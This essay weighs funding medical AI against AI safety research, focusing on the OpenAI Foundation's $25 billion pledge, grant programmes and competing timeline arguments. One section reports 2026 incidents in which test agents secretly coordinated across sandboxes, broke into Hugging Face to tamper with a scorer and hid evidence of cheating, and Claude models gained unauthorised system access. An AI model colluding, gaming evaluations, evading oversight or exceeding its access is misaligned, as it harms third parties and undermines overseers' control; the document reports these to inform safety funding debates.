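# Medical AI now or AI safety research first: the opportunity costs

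## The choice and who has to make it

Medical AI is the use of artificial intelligence in biomedical research and patient care. AI safety research is work meant to stop advanced AI (future systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work) from causing catastrophe. Both need money, computing power and skilled people, so anyone with a limited supply of these must decide how much to give each. People disagree about that decision mostly because they disagree about timing. One side expects later AI systems to do today's medical work better and for less money, and argues that safety research helps only if it comes before the dangerous systems do. The other side replies that patients are dying now, and that medicine will have to wait for data, clinical trials and delivery however capable AI becomes.

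### Opportunity cost and the extra dollar

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative that the chooser gives up. Suppose a small foundation has $1 million and two good applications, each needing the full amount. A group of rural clinics wants software that screens patients for eye disease, which the foundation expects would save the sight of 40 people. A university team wants to test whether AI models hide their intentions from the people who supervise them. If the foundation funds the safety tests, the opportunity cost is the sight of those 40 people, and if it funds the screening, the opportunity cost is whatever the tests would have revealed. A third, weaker application would not change either opportunity cost, because the foundation can fund only one.

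The example is about one more grant, so the funder needs to know what the extra money would do, which may differ greatly from the average effect of past spending. Knowing whether medicine or AI safety matters more overall is not enough to decide this. Even a cause of the highest importance could be a poor use of the next grant, for example if clinics already own all the software their staff have time to run, or if every competent safety team already has as much money as it can spend.

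The effect of a grant also depends on what other funders would have done without it. If a health ministry would have bought the screening software anyway, the foundation's grant frees $1 million in the ministry's budget rather than saving anyone's sight, and its real effect is whatever the ministry does with that money. This problem of counterfactual funding applies just as much to safety research.

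### The OpenAI Foundation's pledge

The clearest real case of this choice is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit with shares in the business worth about $130 billion. The chair of its board, Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". Taylor did not say how the money would be divided between the two and gave no timetable. In December, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) noted that the Foundation still had not said how quickly it would grant the money.

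This was a very large promise from an organisation that had given little in recent years. The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The pledge is roughly 15% of the Foundation's holdings, which were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Those holdings are a stake in OpenAI, so the money available for either cause rises and falls with the company's value.

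In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* set out a plan to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum covers health, resilience, jobs and the economy, and community programmes, so only part of it counts towards the $25 billion pledge. Even if all of it did, spending $1 billion a year would take 25 years to use up the pledge, which is slow for money meant partly to prepare for advanced AI. The Foundation presumably intends to speed up, since Taylor wrote of ramping up quickly. It seems to have met its first target early. By the start of December, it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting.

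Most of the people who make the choice also oversee the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit business. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026. The overlap bears on the choice between health and safety because independent safety research may find faults in OpenAI's own models, which makes it a less comfortable cause for the company than a new Alzheimer's drug.

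### Three kinds of medical AI spending

Money for medical AI can buy tools for clinics, such as software that reads scans or drafts a doctor's notes. It can pay for biomedical research in which AI models suggest drug targets or design molecules. It can also pay for the complementary inputs AI needs to produce cures, such as patient data, clinical trials and factories. An argument for delaying one kind of spending may not apply to another. A clinic that buys a diagnostic tool this year could perhaps have bought a better one next year, but a good dataset may become more valuable as the models that learn from it improve.

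The Foundation's health money goes mostly to research and inputs. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, another large funder. The Foundation has renamed the programme from "Health" to "Life Sciences" to reflect its focus on biology and medical research.

Its first grants went to Alzheimer's disease. In April 2026 Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer’s*, announced more than $100 million for six research institutions, then in the last stages of agreement. The money pays for five lines of work:

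- The Arc Institute will expose organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, to different combinations of genetic and environmental risk factors. Researchers train AI models on the results, use the models to plan the next experiments, and so build up a map of what causes the disease.
- The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington will design new drugs with AI, and its partners will test them in cells, tissues and animals. Companies and universities have put over 100 Alzheimer's drugs through clinical trials since 2000, and almost all of them failed or had unwanted side effects.
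- EvE Bio, a nonprofit, will help create open datasets for predicting how drugs act.
- The University of California, San Francisco will look for biomarkers, measurable signs of disease in blood or other samples, which help doctors with diagnosis and help researchers tell whether a drug is working.
- Researchers will test treatments that have no patent protection, such as lithium orotate and a shingles vaccine. There is some evidence for these, but companies have little reason to pay for trials of a product that anyone can sell.

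The first two are AI in research, although both also pay for a lot of ordinary laboratory work. The rest are mainly complementary inputs. For example, a trial of lithium orotate would be worth running even without AI, and it counts as medical AI spending here only because the Foundation pays for it as part of a medical AI programme.

The second health programme consists almost entirely of inputs. In *Public Data for Health* (15 September 2026), Mahajan and Trefethen announced more than $125 million for open scientific datasets. They point out that in parts of mathematics AI can produce a breakthrough that people can verify without collecting new data, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need more observations of the world as well as better models.

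Their example grants show how different such data can be. OpenADMET will build datasets and run blinded competitions on predicting how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers could not predict this. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed or shelved drugs, including correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration. The University of North Carolina will work on personalised cancer vaccines. Designers of these vaccines now predict from a tumour's gene sequence which targets appear on the surface of its cells, because measuring the targets directly is difficult and expensive. The university will measure them directly for hundreds of tumours, along with the immune system's reaction to each target. According to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M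 grant for research* (2026), it receives $40 million. That is nearly a third of the announced total.

### AI resilience is broader than AI safety research

The other half of the pledge is for AI resilience, a looser label. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the AI resilience programme, defined resilience in *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026) as all the measures society needs to limit the risks of AI and so get the most benefit from it. He named four areas to start with. Bio-resilience covers defences against engineered pandemics, such as early detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Cyber-resilience means helping organisations that cannot afford strong computer security. The third area is research on how AI affects young people's learning and development. The fourth, model safety, covers whether AI systems are truthful and reliable and do what people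 intend.

Only model safety is clearly AI safety research. That field includes alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous behaviour. Bio-resilience is a borderline case, since it could prevent someone from causing a catastrophe with the help of AI. But bio-resilience measures such as air filters do not make any AI system less likely to escape its operators' control. A reader who mistakes the resilience budget for a safety research budget will overestimate spending on safety research, perhaps by a lot.

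Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers alignment critical but "only one part of the puzzle". He put it more sharply to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*: "There is no way to align fire." The comparison works for AI's effects on jobs and its use by criminals, but less well for the danger that most concerns safety researchers. Fire has no aims of its own, while Zaremba himself describes models that might end up "pursuing goals beyond their design".

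The Foundation has not published how it splits the $25 billion, or its grants so far, between health and resilience. The sums it has announced give a partial breakdown.

| Programme | Announced | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's (health) | April 2026 | more than $100 million |
| Public Data for Health | September 2026 | more than $125 million |
| AI resilience, all four areas | June 2026 | more than $130 million, not yet final |
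| Jobs and economic futures | May 2026 | $250 million |
| Community nonprofits, second round | October 2026 | $50 million |

These figures put health ahead, with about $225 million to resilience's $130 million. That is weak evidence of the Foundation's priorities, since the resilience total is three months older than the latest health figure in the table and more grants were on the way. Health funding has also grown since. In December, GW Today's *OpenAI Foundation $74.8 Million Grant Supports Milken Institute SPH Research Consortium* (2026) reported a grant for research on tens of thousands of mothers and children in seven countries, though this may overlap with the public data programme. There is no figure for model safety alone. Splitting the resilience total evenly among its four areas would have given model safety about $33 million in June, but that is only a guess at the scale.

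### Computing power and people

Money is the easiest of the three resources to count and move, but it does not always buy the other two. The OpenAI Foundation has advertised for someone to secure tokens (the units of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models), access to models, and computing power to buy or rent. The advert mentions possible "compute crunches", or shortages of computing power. In a crunch, a processor running a protein-folding model cannot also run a test for deceptive behaviour, however large the grant budget.

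The shortage already affects who can do safety research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that some alignment work is often hard for independent researchers because it needs the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power. A university grant will not remove that obstacle unless it comes with access to models.

The only people medical AI and AI safety research compete for are those who understand machine learning well enough to work on either, and the much smaller number who can build and manage a large programme. A neurologist who runs clinical trials is unlikely to take up interpretability, and few safety researchers could run a trial.

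### Other funders with the same choice

Governments pay for medical research, and some now pay for safety research too. The UK government's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, and OpenAI promised the fund $7.5 million in February 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026). Among foundations, Coefficient Giving has long supported both causes. Besides the health grants that Trefethen oversaw, it funds Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings.

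The AI laboratories face the choice most directly, because they own the computing power and employ many of the people. They also give some money away. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share a little over $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Laboratories can give far more in kind. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI the company, rather than its Foundation, promised $1 billion in subsidised model access, training and support to help defend essential services against cyberattack. That equals the Foundation's minimum for a year across all its programmes, although a discount on a company's own product costs the company less than the same sum in cash.

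People who have thought about where the extra dollar, processor or researcher should go hold four main positions:

- Safety research should come first, because advanced AI will do most of today's medical work better and more cheaply if it is safe, and nobody can make it safe after the catastrophe.
- Medical AI should have the resources now, because people are dying now and even a far more capable AI would need data, trials and delivery systems that take years to build.
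- Reaching advanced AI sooner is itself the best way to save lives, because everyone who dies while the world waits for it is someone it might have cured.
- Medicine should get specialised AI systems built for its own problems, which would bring patients much of the benefit without a race to build general AI.

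## The case for safety research first

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the OpenAI Foundation's health pledge within days. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, an October 2025 attack on the company's restructuring, he called health "a generally worthy cause that is highly off mission". The mission is to ensure that AGI (artificial general intelligence, another name for advanced AI) benefits all of humanity. Mowshowitz saw nothing wrong with curing diseases, but he thought that paying for it now would not advance that mission. He also expected much of the health money to return to OpenAI and to serve as good publicity.

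He was only a little happier with the other half of the pledge. He presumed that about $12 billion would go to AI resilience, and he thought most of it would fund worthwhile work that was unlikely to decide whether advanced AI turns out well. So moving the health money into resilience, as the Foundation defines it, would not satisfy him. He also wrote that $25 billion could make a real difference if the Foundation spent it soon, but would matter much less as an endowment paid out over a long time.

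An argument from OpenAI's mission applies only to foundations that share that mission. A commenter under the post made a more general case, replying to someone who thought better health was one of the main ways AI should benefit people. The commenter expected that anything AI can do now, it will do "vastly better and cheaper" in a future with AGI. The same money might therefore help people more if spent on making AGI development go well.

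When the other person answered that people are dying now, the commenter replied that regulation mostly limits progress in health, and that current or near-term AI will not change that much. On OpenAI's own timelines, patients would therefore see no results before someone had built AI close enough to AGI to be really dangerous. The commenter added that companies will pay for medical AI anyway because it will be very profitable, whereas few other funders are willing to put another $25 billion into making future AI safer.

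The commenter wrote that "of course" people should use AI to speed up medicine as soon as they can. The commenter would have found the case for health spending more persuasive if all the AI laboratories had slowed their push towards AGI and moved resources to both alignment and good causes like health. The disagreement is about what a nonprofit should pay for while that push continues.

### Four premises and what each supports

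The argument has four premises:

- Supersession: later AI will do today's medical work better and more cheaply.
- Delay: medical AI that someone funds today will not reach patients until after dangerous AI exists.
- Other funders: companies will pay for medical AI anyway, while few others would fund safety research on this scale.
- Deadline: safety research is useful only if it comes before the dangerous systems do.

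The commenter stated the first three more or less outright and took the deadline for granted. But the deadline does most of the work.

Supersession alone gives a donor no reason to fund safety research. The small foundation could spend $1 million on eye screening now and save the sight of 40 people. If by 2031 the same sum will buy software that saves the sight of 200, the foundation has a reason to invest its money and buy the screening then, although the 40 people would go blind in the meantime. But it could just as well spend the money on mosquito nets, which better software will not replace. Whether medical AI will get cheaper in this way is a separate question, and so is whether safety research would also gain from waiting.

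The delay in getting drugs to patients is, on its own, if anything a reason to start medical work sooner. If a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, one that researchers begin in 2026 arrives in 2036. A better drug that advanced AI designs in 2031 arrives in 2041 if it goes through the same process, so patients would have had the older drug for five years. Delay helps the case for safety in only two situations. First, advanced AI might also shorten trials and approvals enough for the later drug to overtake the earlier one. The commenter left this possibility open, doubting only that current and near-term AI would speed up regulation. Second, a catastrophe might come before 2036, so that nobody gets either drug, but this is the deadline premise again.

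The argument that medicine has other funders gives a nonprofit good reason to avoid projects a company would have paid for, but it is weak for projects no company wants, such as the unpatented treatments and open datasets that the OpenAI Foundation funds. It also doesn't favor safety research over the many other causes that are short of funders.

Of the four arguments, only the deadline gives a reason to fund safety research now. Combined with supersession, it implies that a funder should pay for safety first and medicine afterwards, because medical spending loses little by waiting, while safety research loses all its value if it misses the deadline. Delay and the presence of other funders reduce what patients give up under that choice.

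Even together, the four arguments address only when safety research has to happen, not whether more money would make it succeed. The stakes are so large that even a small effect would be enough to justify the spending. If the chance of human extinction were 10% and a research programme cut it to 9.9%, the programme would save about eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Nobody knows whether $25 billion would achieve that reduction, a far larger one, or none.

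### Why supporters think the deadline is near

When Mowshowitz and the commenter wrote in late 2025, the case for a near deadline rested largely on forecasts. In 2026, its supporters could also cite things AI models had done.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents running in separate test environments found a way to exchange messages and used it to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they were doing so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick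 it or tamper with it. Some also tried to hide evidence of cheating from the records of their actions.

The agents were trying to get a better test score, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Safety researchers are still worried by how far the agents went for something so trivial. They attacked a real company, and hundreds of them worked together despite being kept in separate environments. More capable agents with the same habits could do much more damage.

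Other companies have had this problem too. METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these partly to lax security and partly to two alignment faults: "motivated reasoning", and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in its reports on earlier models but had not managed to train them out.

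Better training may not be enough if its effects stay narrow. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might then behave well in situations like those it trained on and badly elsewhere. However, *AI safety at the frontier*, a round-up of research papers, highlights a finding that alignment training generalises when it teaches models, across varied contexts, why to behave in a certain way rather than just what to do.

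That finding supports the safety-first case because it suggests that alignment research can make progress, which a funder needs to believe before paying for it. But if progress comes easily enough, the laboratories may solve the problem without outside funding, which would weaken the case.

Developers catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but Lindsey says this works less well as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team has shifted from its long-term attempt to understand models fully towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

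In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks, also speaking for himself, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

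Hubinger's worry is about future systems. Posting as evhub (2025), he called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In September 2026 he still considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, but was concerned about superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. The incidents of 2026 are therefore less direct evidence than they look. They show that developers cannot fully control today's agents, but the deadline for safety research depends on how soon much stronger systems arrive.

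Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one of the people who divide its money accepts something like the premise that safety research has a deadline.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in response to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. More than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. This is decent evidence that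 the concern extends beyond the companies. It is weaker evidence about when the danger might arrive, and researchers who want more safety research may not want it at the expense of medicine.

Nolan reports that the companies' executives say more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when the models do not. Both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best it had released.

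The claim that alignment is unsolved looks solid, since the people responsible for solving it say so and the incidents support them. Whether only a few years remain to solve it is much more a matter of expert judgement.

### Can outside money reach the problem?

The commenter who defended health spending also objected that OpenAI's own "core group" of researchers would have to solve the key safety problems. They argued that nobody can make a self-improving system safe from the outside, because its safety and capability are too closely linked for different people to handle. In their view, the Foundation could advise on plans and review them, but it would not know how to do the work itself and would do better with wider problems such as cybersecurity and engineered pandemics. If that is right, the Foundation's mix of health and resilience spending is sensible, and a large transfer to alignment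 research would achieve little.

This argument has some merit. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so no outsider could have studied it without the company's help. Talent also moves into AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a senior research post at one of the main outside funders of AI safety to help design Claude's character.

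Independent safety organisations have mostly made their case by example. In one clear case, outsiders learned something important about an unreleased model. Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, so their independence depended on other funding.

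The access had limits, though. Greenblatt notes that the agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were any good. Nearly all the data came from a single week, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. One reader, commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US crash investigators get, by law if the companies would not grant it voluntarily.

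According to The Decoder, METR also proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. If this becomes normal, outside funders will be able to pay for a good deal of scrutiny. However, scrutiny is not a method for aligning superintelligence, and a project that takes three people six days will use only a small part of $25 billion.

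Outside funding for safety research may matter more if the laboratories' own approaches are inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks its approaches can solve the safety problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem goes well beyond them. A donor can add little to the company's work if those approaches are enough, but otherwise someone needs to try different ones, and a company in a commercial race may not fund them.

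The OpenAI Foundation is also less of an outsider than the objection assumes. Under the terms Mowshowitz described in 2025, it has access to the company's advanced research, models and employees. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, which no ordinary donor can do. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If he is right, the main obstacle to the Foundation doing core safety work is its own reluctance to use its powers.

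## The case for medical AI now

The commenter who defended health spending under Mowshowitz's post agreed that later AI will do medical work better, but did not think this was a reason to wait. AI improves continuously, so any given task gets easier each year, and anyone who keeps waiting for it to get easier will never start. Meanwhile, the commenter wrote, more than a million people die each week. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, gives an equivalent figure of about 150,000 a day.

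The commenter also doubted that AGI will arrive at a clear moment and suddenly make medical work cheap. They expected AI to far surpass people at many tasks, including many in biomedical research, while still lacking some ordinary human abilities. A funder who waits for AGI might therefore have no obvious date to stop waiting.

This reply works well against supersession alone, but less well against the full safety-first argument. Supporters of that argument do not intend to wait forever, and their plan works whether progress is smooth or sudden. The death count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers every cause, and nearly all of those people would die whichever grant the funder chose.

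The commenter's other main argument was that AI will not become useful in medicine until people apply it there. They doubted that medical skill would follow from general intelligence "automatically and super rapidly". They expected AI to work first as a research assistant, then as a researcher and only later as a superhuman one, and thought someone would have to push it through these stages in each field. If so, a funder who postpones medical AI also postpones the practice it needs. AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits this view fairly well. As Mahajan and Trefethen point out, it relied on a public collection of known protein structures and was shown to work in an existing competition. But that shows a need for data more clearly than a need for practice. A much more capable general model might need little training in biology and still be unable to make progress without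 the measurements.

The commenter conceded that regulation holds medicine back in many countries, but thought much of the world could adopt new treatments quickly, and noted that some patients already travel for care. They also hoped that working on health would show AI systems what people value. There is little reason to count on this, because Lindsey found that character training often has only narrow effects.

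### What AI can and cannot speed up

Jacob Trefethen made a more detailed case in 2025, before he took over the OpenAI Foundation's health programme. He wrote three blog posts, including *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure* and *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure*. He then went through each stage of making a drug with the science writer Saloni Dattani in a podcast episode of more than four hours, *Will AI solve medicine?* He thinks rapid AI progress will not by itself bring rapid medical progress, because several of those stages do not depend mainly on intelligence.

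Dattani and Trefethen are most hopeful about using AI to find new drugs. AI does best where researchers already have plenty of well-organised data, as they do for many proteins. It may also be good at finding new uses for old drugs, which researchers now sometimes discover by chance. In the 1990s, researchers tested a drug called xanomeline on Alzheimer's patients and noticed that it reduced hallucinations. It also made people vomit, so its developers shelved it. Others later worked out that a second drug, trospium, could block its effects outside the brain, and US regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. Trefethen hopes that AI could find such leads sooner by reading papers, case reports and doctors' notes, if privacy rules allow it.

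Dattani added that most leads fail when researchers test them in cells, animals and people, and that AI has little data to learn from on many neglected conditions. About 5% of people have some rare disease, but each disease affects so few of them that doctors know little about it. She thinks AI could help these patients a lot, but only after someone has collected the data, for example by sequencing their whole genomes.

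The next stage is laboratory testing. Animals are often a poor guide to how a drug will affect people, and organoids are still limited. Computer models of cells could eventually replace some of this work, but they are at an early stage, and researchers need experiments to check them.

AI can also help with clinical trials by proposing drugs that are more likely to work, matching patients to trials and finding better biomarkers. However, a trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse. Curing hepatitis C takes about three months, and treating hepatitis D sometimes takes a year or two. AI does not shorten either treatment unless it finds a better drug.

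Trefethen is more pessimistic about safety data than about data on whether a drug works. A drug that causes nausea usually does so immediately, but a daily pill to prevent Alzheimer's might cause brain bleeds that start two years later. He struggles to see how AI would remove the need for several years of data in real people, especially for preventive drugs, since healthy people will accept less risk than sick ones.

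Rare side effects also take large numbers of patients to detect. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, they need about 3,000 patients, however capable the system that designed the drug. Trefethen did say that someone he highly respects had told him he was far too conservative about safety data, and he said he was not sure.

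After a drug passes its trials, someone has to manufacture it. Factories can produce the active ingredient of an ordinary pill for pennies, but antibodies are much more expensive. Trefethen thinks children in West Africa should by now be getting antibodies against malaria before each rainy season. They aren't, because after 50 years of improvements manufacturers still can't get the cost below $10 per gram. He expects the cost to fall through large investments and years of adjustments in real factories, with AI playing only a small part. Treatments that use a patient's own cells are even harder to manufacture, because each one has to be made separately.

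Delivery may be the hardest stage for AI to change. Researchers in China discovered artemisinin, a cheap and effective malaria drug, about 50 years ago, yet malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year. Some of those people live too far from a clinic, and others get fake or substandard pills. Dattani gave a smaller example, in which she had the right instructions but needed someone trained to carry them out. She had vertigo, which can come from loose crystals in the inner ear, and she found instructions online for the head movements that put them back. She felt even worse after trying them herself, but the same movements largely worked when a nurse did them for her.

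Money is a bottleneck too. Annual health spending is about $12,000 per person in the United States and $90 in Nigeria, so companies have far more reason to work on the diseases of rich countries. New antibiotics sell badly even in rich countries, because doctors save them for the most serious cases to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. The UK is trying a subscription, paying a fixed sum each year however little of the drug it uses. AI models are getting good at finding new antibiotics, but without an arrangement like this, few companies will pay to take them through trials.

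The last bottleneck is trust. The measles vaccine works very well, but some parents refuse it. Trefethen called trust a wild card, because AI could flood people with false information or give them better advice than they get now. He guessed that chatbots had so far improved matters, since most people would otherwise ask their friends.

Trefethen also argued against leaving all this to future AI. He imagined a "digital university" of AI scientists and predicted that it would recommend some things experts already know, such as paying for antibiotics by subscription. In his view, governments and donors could start on those immediately and would be glad they had, "even if AI goes gangbusters from here". He seems to have kept this view in his new job. In April 2026 he wrote that the Foundation did not expect sudden success in its goal of preventing and treating Alzheimer's.

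I find it helpful to separate two conclusions here, so they are worth stating apart.

Trefethen's argument seriously weakens the claim that later AI will make today's medical spending obsolete, because better AI will not replace a clinic, a stored blood sample or a public health budget. It supports spending on AI itself less strongly. If the nearest clinic is a day's walk from a village, a funder who agrees with Trefethen should pay for a closer clinic rather than a model that designs malaria drugs.

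### Fast and slow help when advanced AI is near

Some people favour health spending now because they expect advanced AI soon and think a donor's help will matter mostly if it arrives before then. Later help would do no good if AI goes very badly, and it may add little if AI goes very well, because AI could then solve most health problems anyway.

A donor who reasons this way should care about how soon a health programme helps people. Some programmes, such as morphine for people dying in pain, help at once and have little effect afterwards. Others keep helping for many years, as donors hope deworming will by letting children grow up healthier and earn more. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, a forum post on global health, argues that people who expect AI to arrive soon and go well should be much less excited about deworming, since rapid economic growth would raise those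 children's incomes anyway.

Suppose a fast programme produces 10 units of benefit this year and nothing later, while a slow one at the same cost produces 2 units a year for 20 years. With no prospect of advanced AI, the slow programme produces 40 units, four times as much as the fast one. But if advanced AI has a fixed chance of arriving each year, and the slow programme adds nothing once it does, the slow programme's expected benefit is lower. It falls to about 17.6 units if the chance is 10% a year, and to 9.9 units, just below the fast programme's 10, if the chance is 20%. Timelines therefore have to be quite short to reverse a large advantage, but longer ones can still greatly reduce it.

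If a catastrophe kills everyone in five years, a child whom a donor saves from malaria today gains only five years. But if advanced AI goes well, the child may live to benefit from it and could have a much longer, healthier life than donors normally assume. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for saving lives less than they weaken the case for deworming.

Short AI timelines favour work that helps patients immediately, so they are a poor reason for most of what the OpenAI Foundation funds. Software can help a clinic this year, but open datasets and new Alzheimer's drugs will take years to help patients. Trefethen's bottlenecks are a reason to start slow work early, so a funder cannot use both arguments to defend the same grant.

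It is also odd for a funder to believe that AI is about to transform the world and respond only by providing pain relief, since such a funder would seem to have good reason to try to influence the outcome. The position makes sense only if safety work is hopeless, already has enough money, or is less useful than its supporters think.

### Doubts about catastrophe and about safety research

Other people reach the same conclusion because they do not expect a catastrophe. Many of them regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Such an invention changes society only after companies have turned it into products and organisations have learned to use them, which can take decades. In that time people see what goes wrong and correct it, and they can choose not to put AI in charge of anything dangerous. Ordinary precautions, such as limiting what a system can access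 and monitoring its actions, should then keep people safe even if alignment is imperfect.

These sceptics also distrust the estimates of AI risk. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so a 10% chance of extinction is a judgement. The comparison with medicine depends heavily on this estimate. If the risk is 0.1% rather than 10%, cutting it by a hundredth of its size would save about 80,000 lives in expectation instead of eight million.

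People who hold a milder version of this view accept that the danger may be real but doubt that safety research can address it yet. Researchers can test their methods only on the models they have, and a method that controls today's models might fail on a much more capable one. If so, a funder would be choosing between helping patients whom doctors can identify now and supporting research whose value nobody can check until it is too late to avert the danger.

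The events of 2026 count against the more confident sceptics. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and no hospital or bank had adopted them. Slow adoption protects people from the harms of widespread use, but not from a system that escapes during testing. Ordinary precautions also failed at some of the companies with the most reason to take them. A sceptic can fairly reply that Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on lax security, which people know how to fix, and that none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. On balance, the incidents make the risk harder to dismiss, but they are little help in estimating whether it is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

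Scepticism of this sort also weakens the case for medical AI. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy should also expect hospitals, which have good reasons to be cautious, to adopt it slowly. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but discoveries have not increased at the same rate, so AI that mainly helps them write more papers may not lead to new cures. A consistent sceptic might prefer to spend the money on vaccines and mosquito nets rather than on medical AI or AI safety research.

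### Would advanced AI speed up trials and factories too?

The main objection to Trefethen is that he describes the bottlenecks as they are today, and advanced AI could remove many of them. Planned Obsolescence argues that anyone who thought people might cure cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do human research work. Trefethen often hears this objection from friends in San Francisco, who picture hundreds of millions of AI scientists working out the smallest set of experiments that would answer a question. He accepts that such systems could bring a lot of scientific progress and that their effects would be very hard to predict, but he still expects manufacturing, delivery and poor incentives to hold medicine back.

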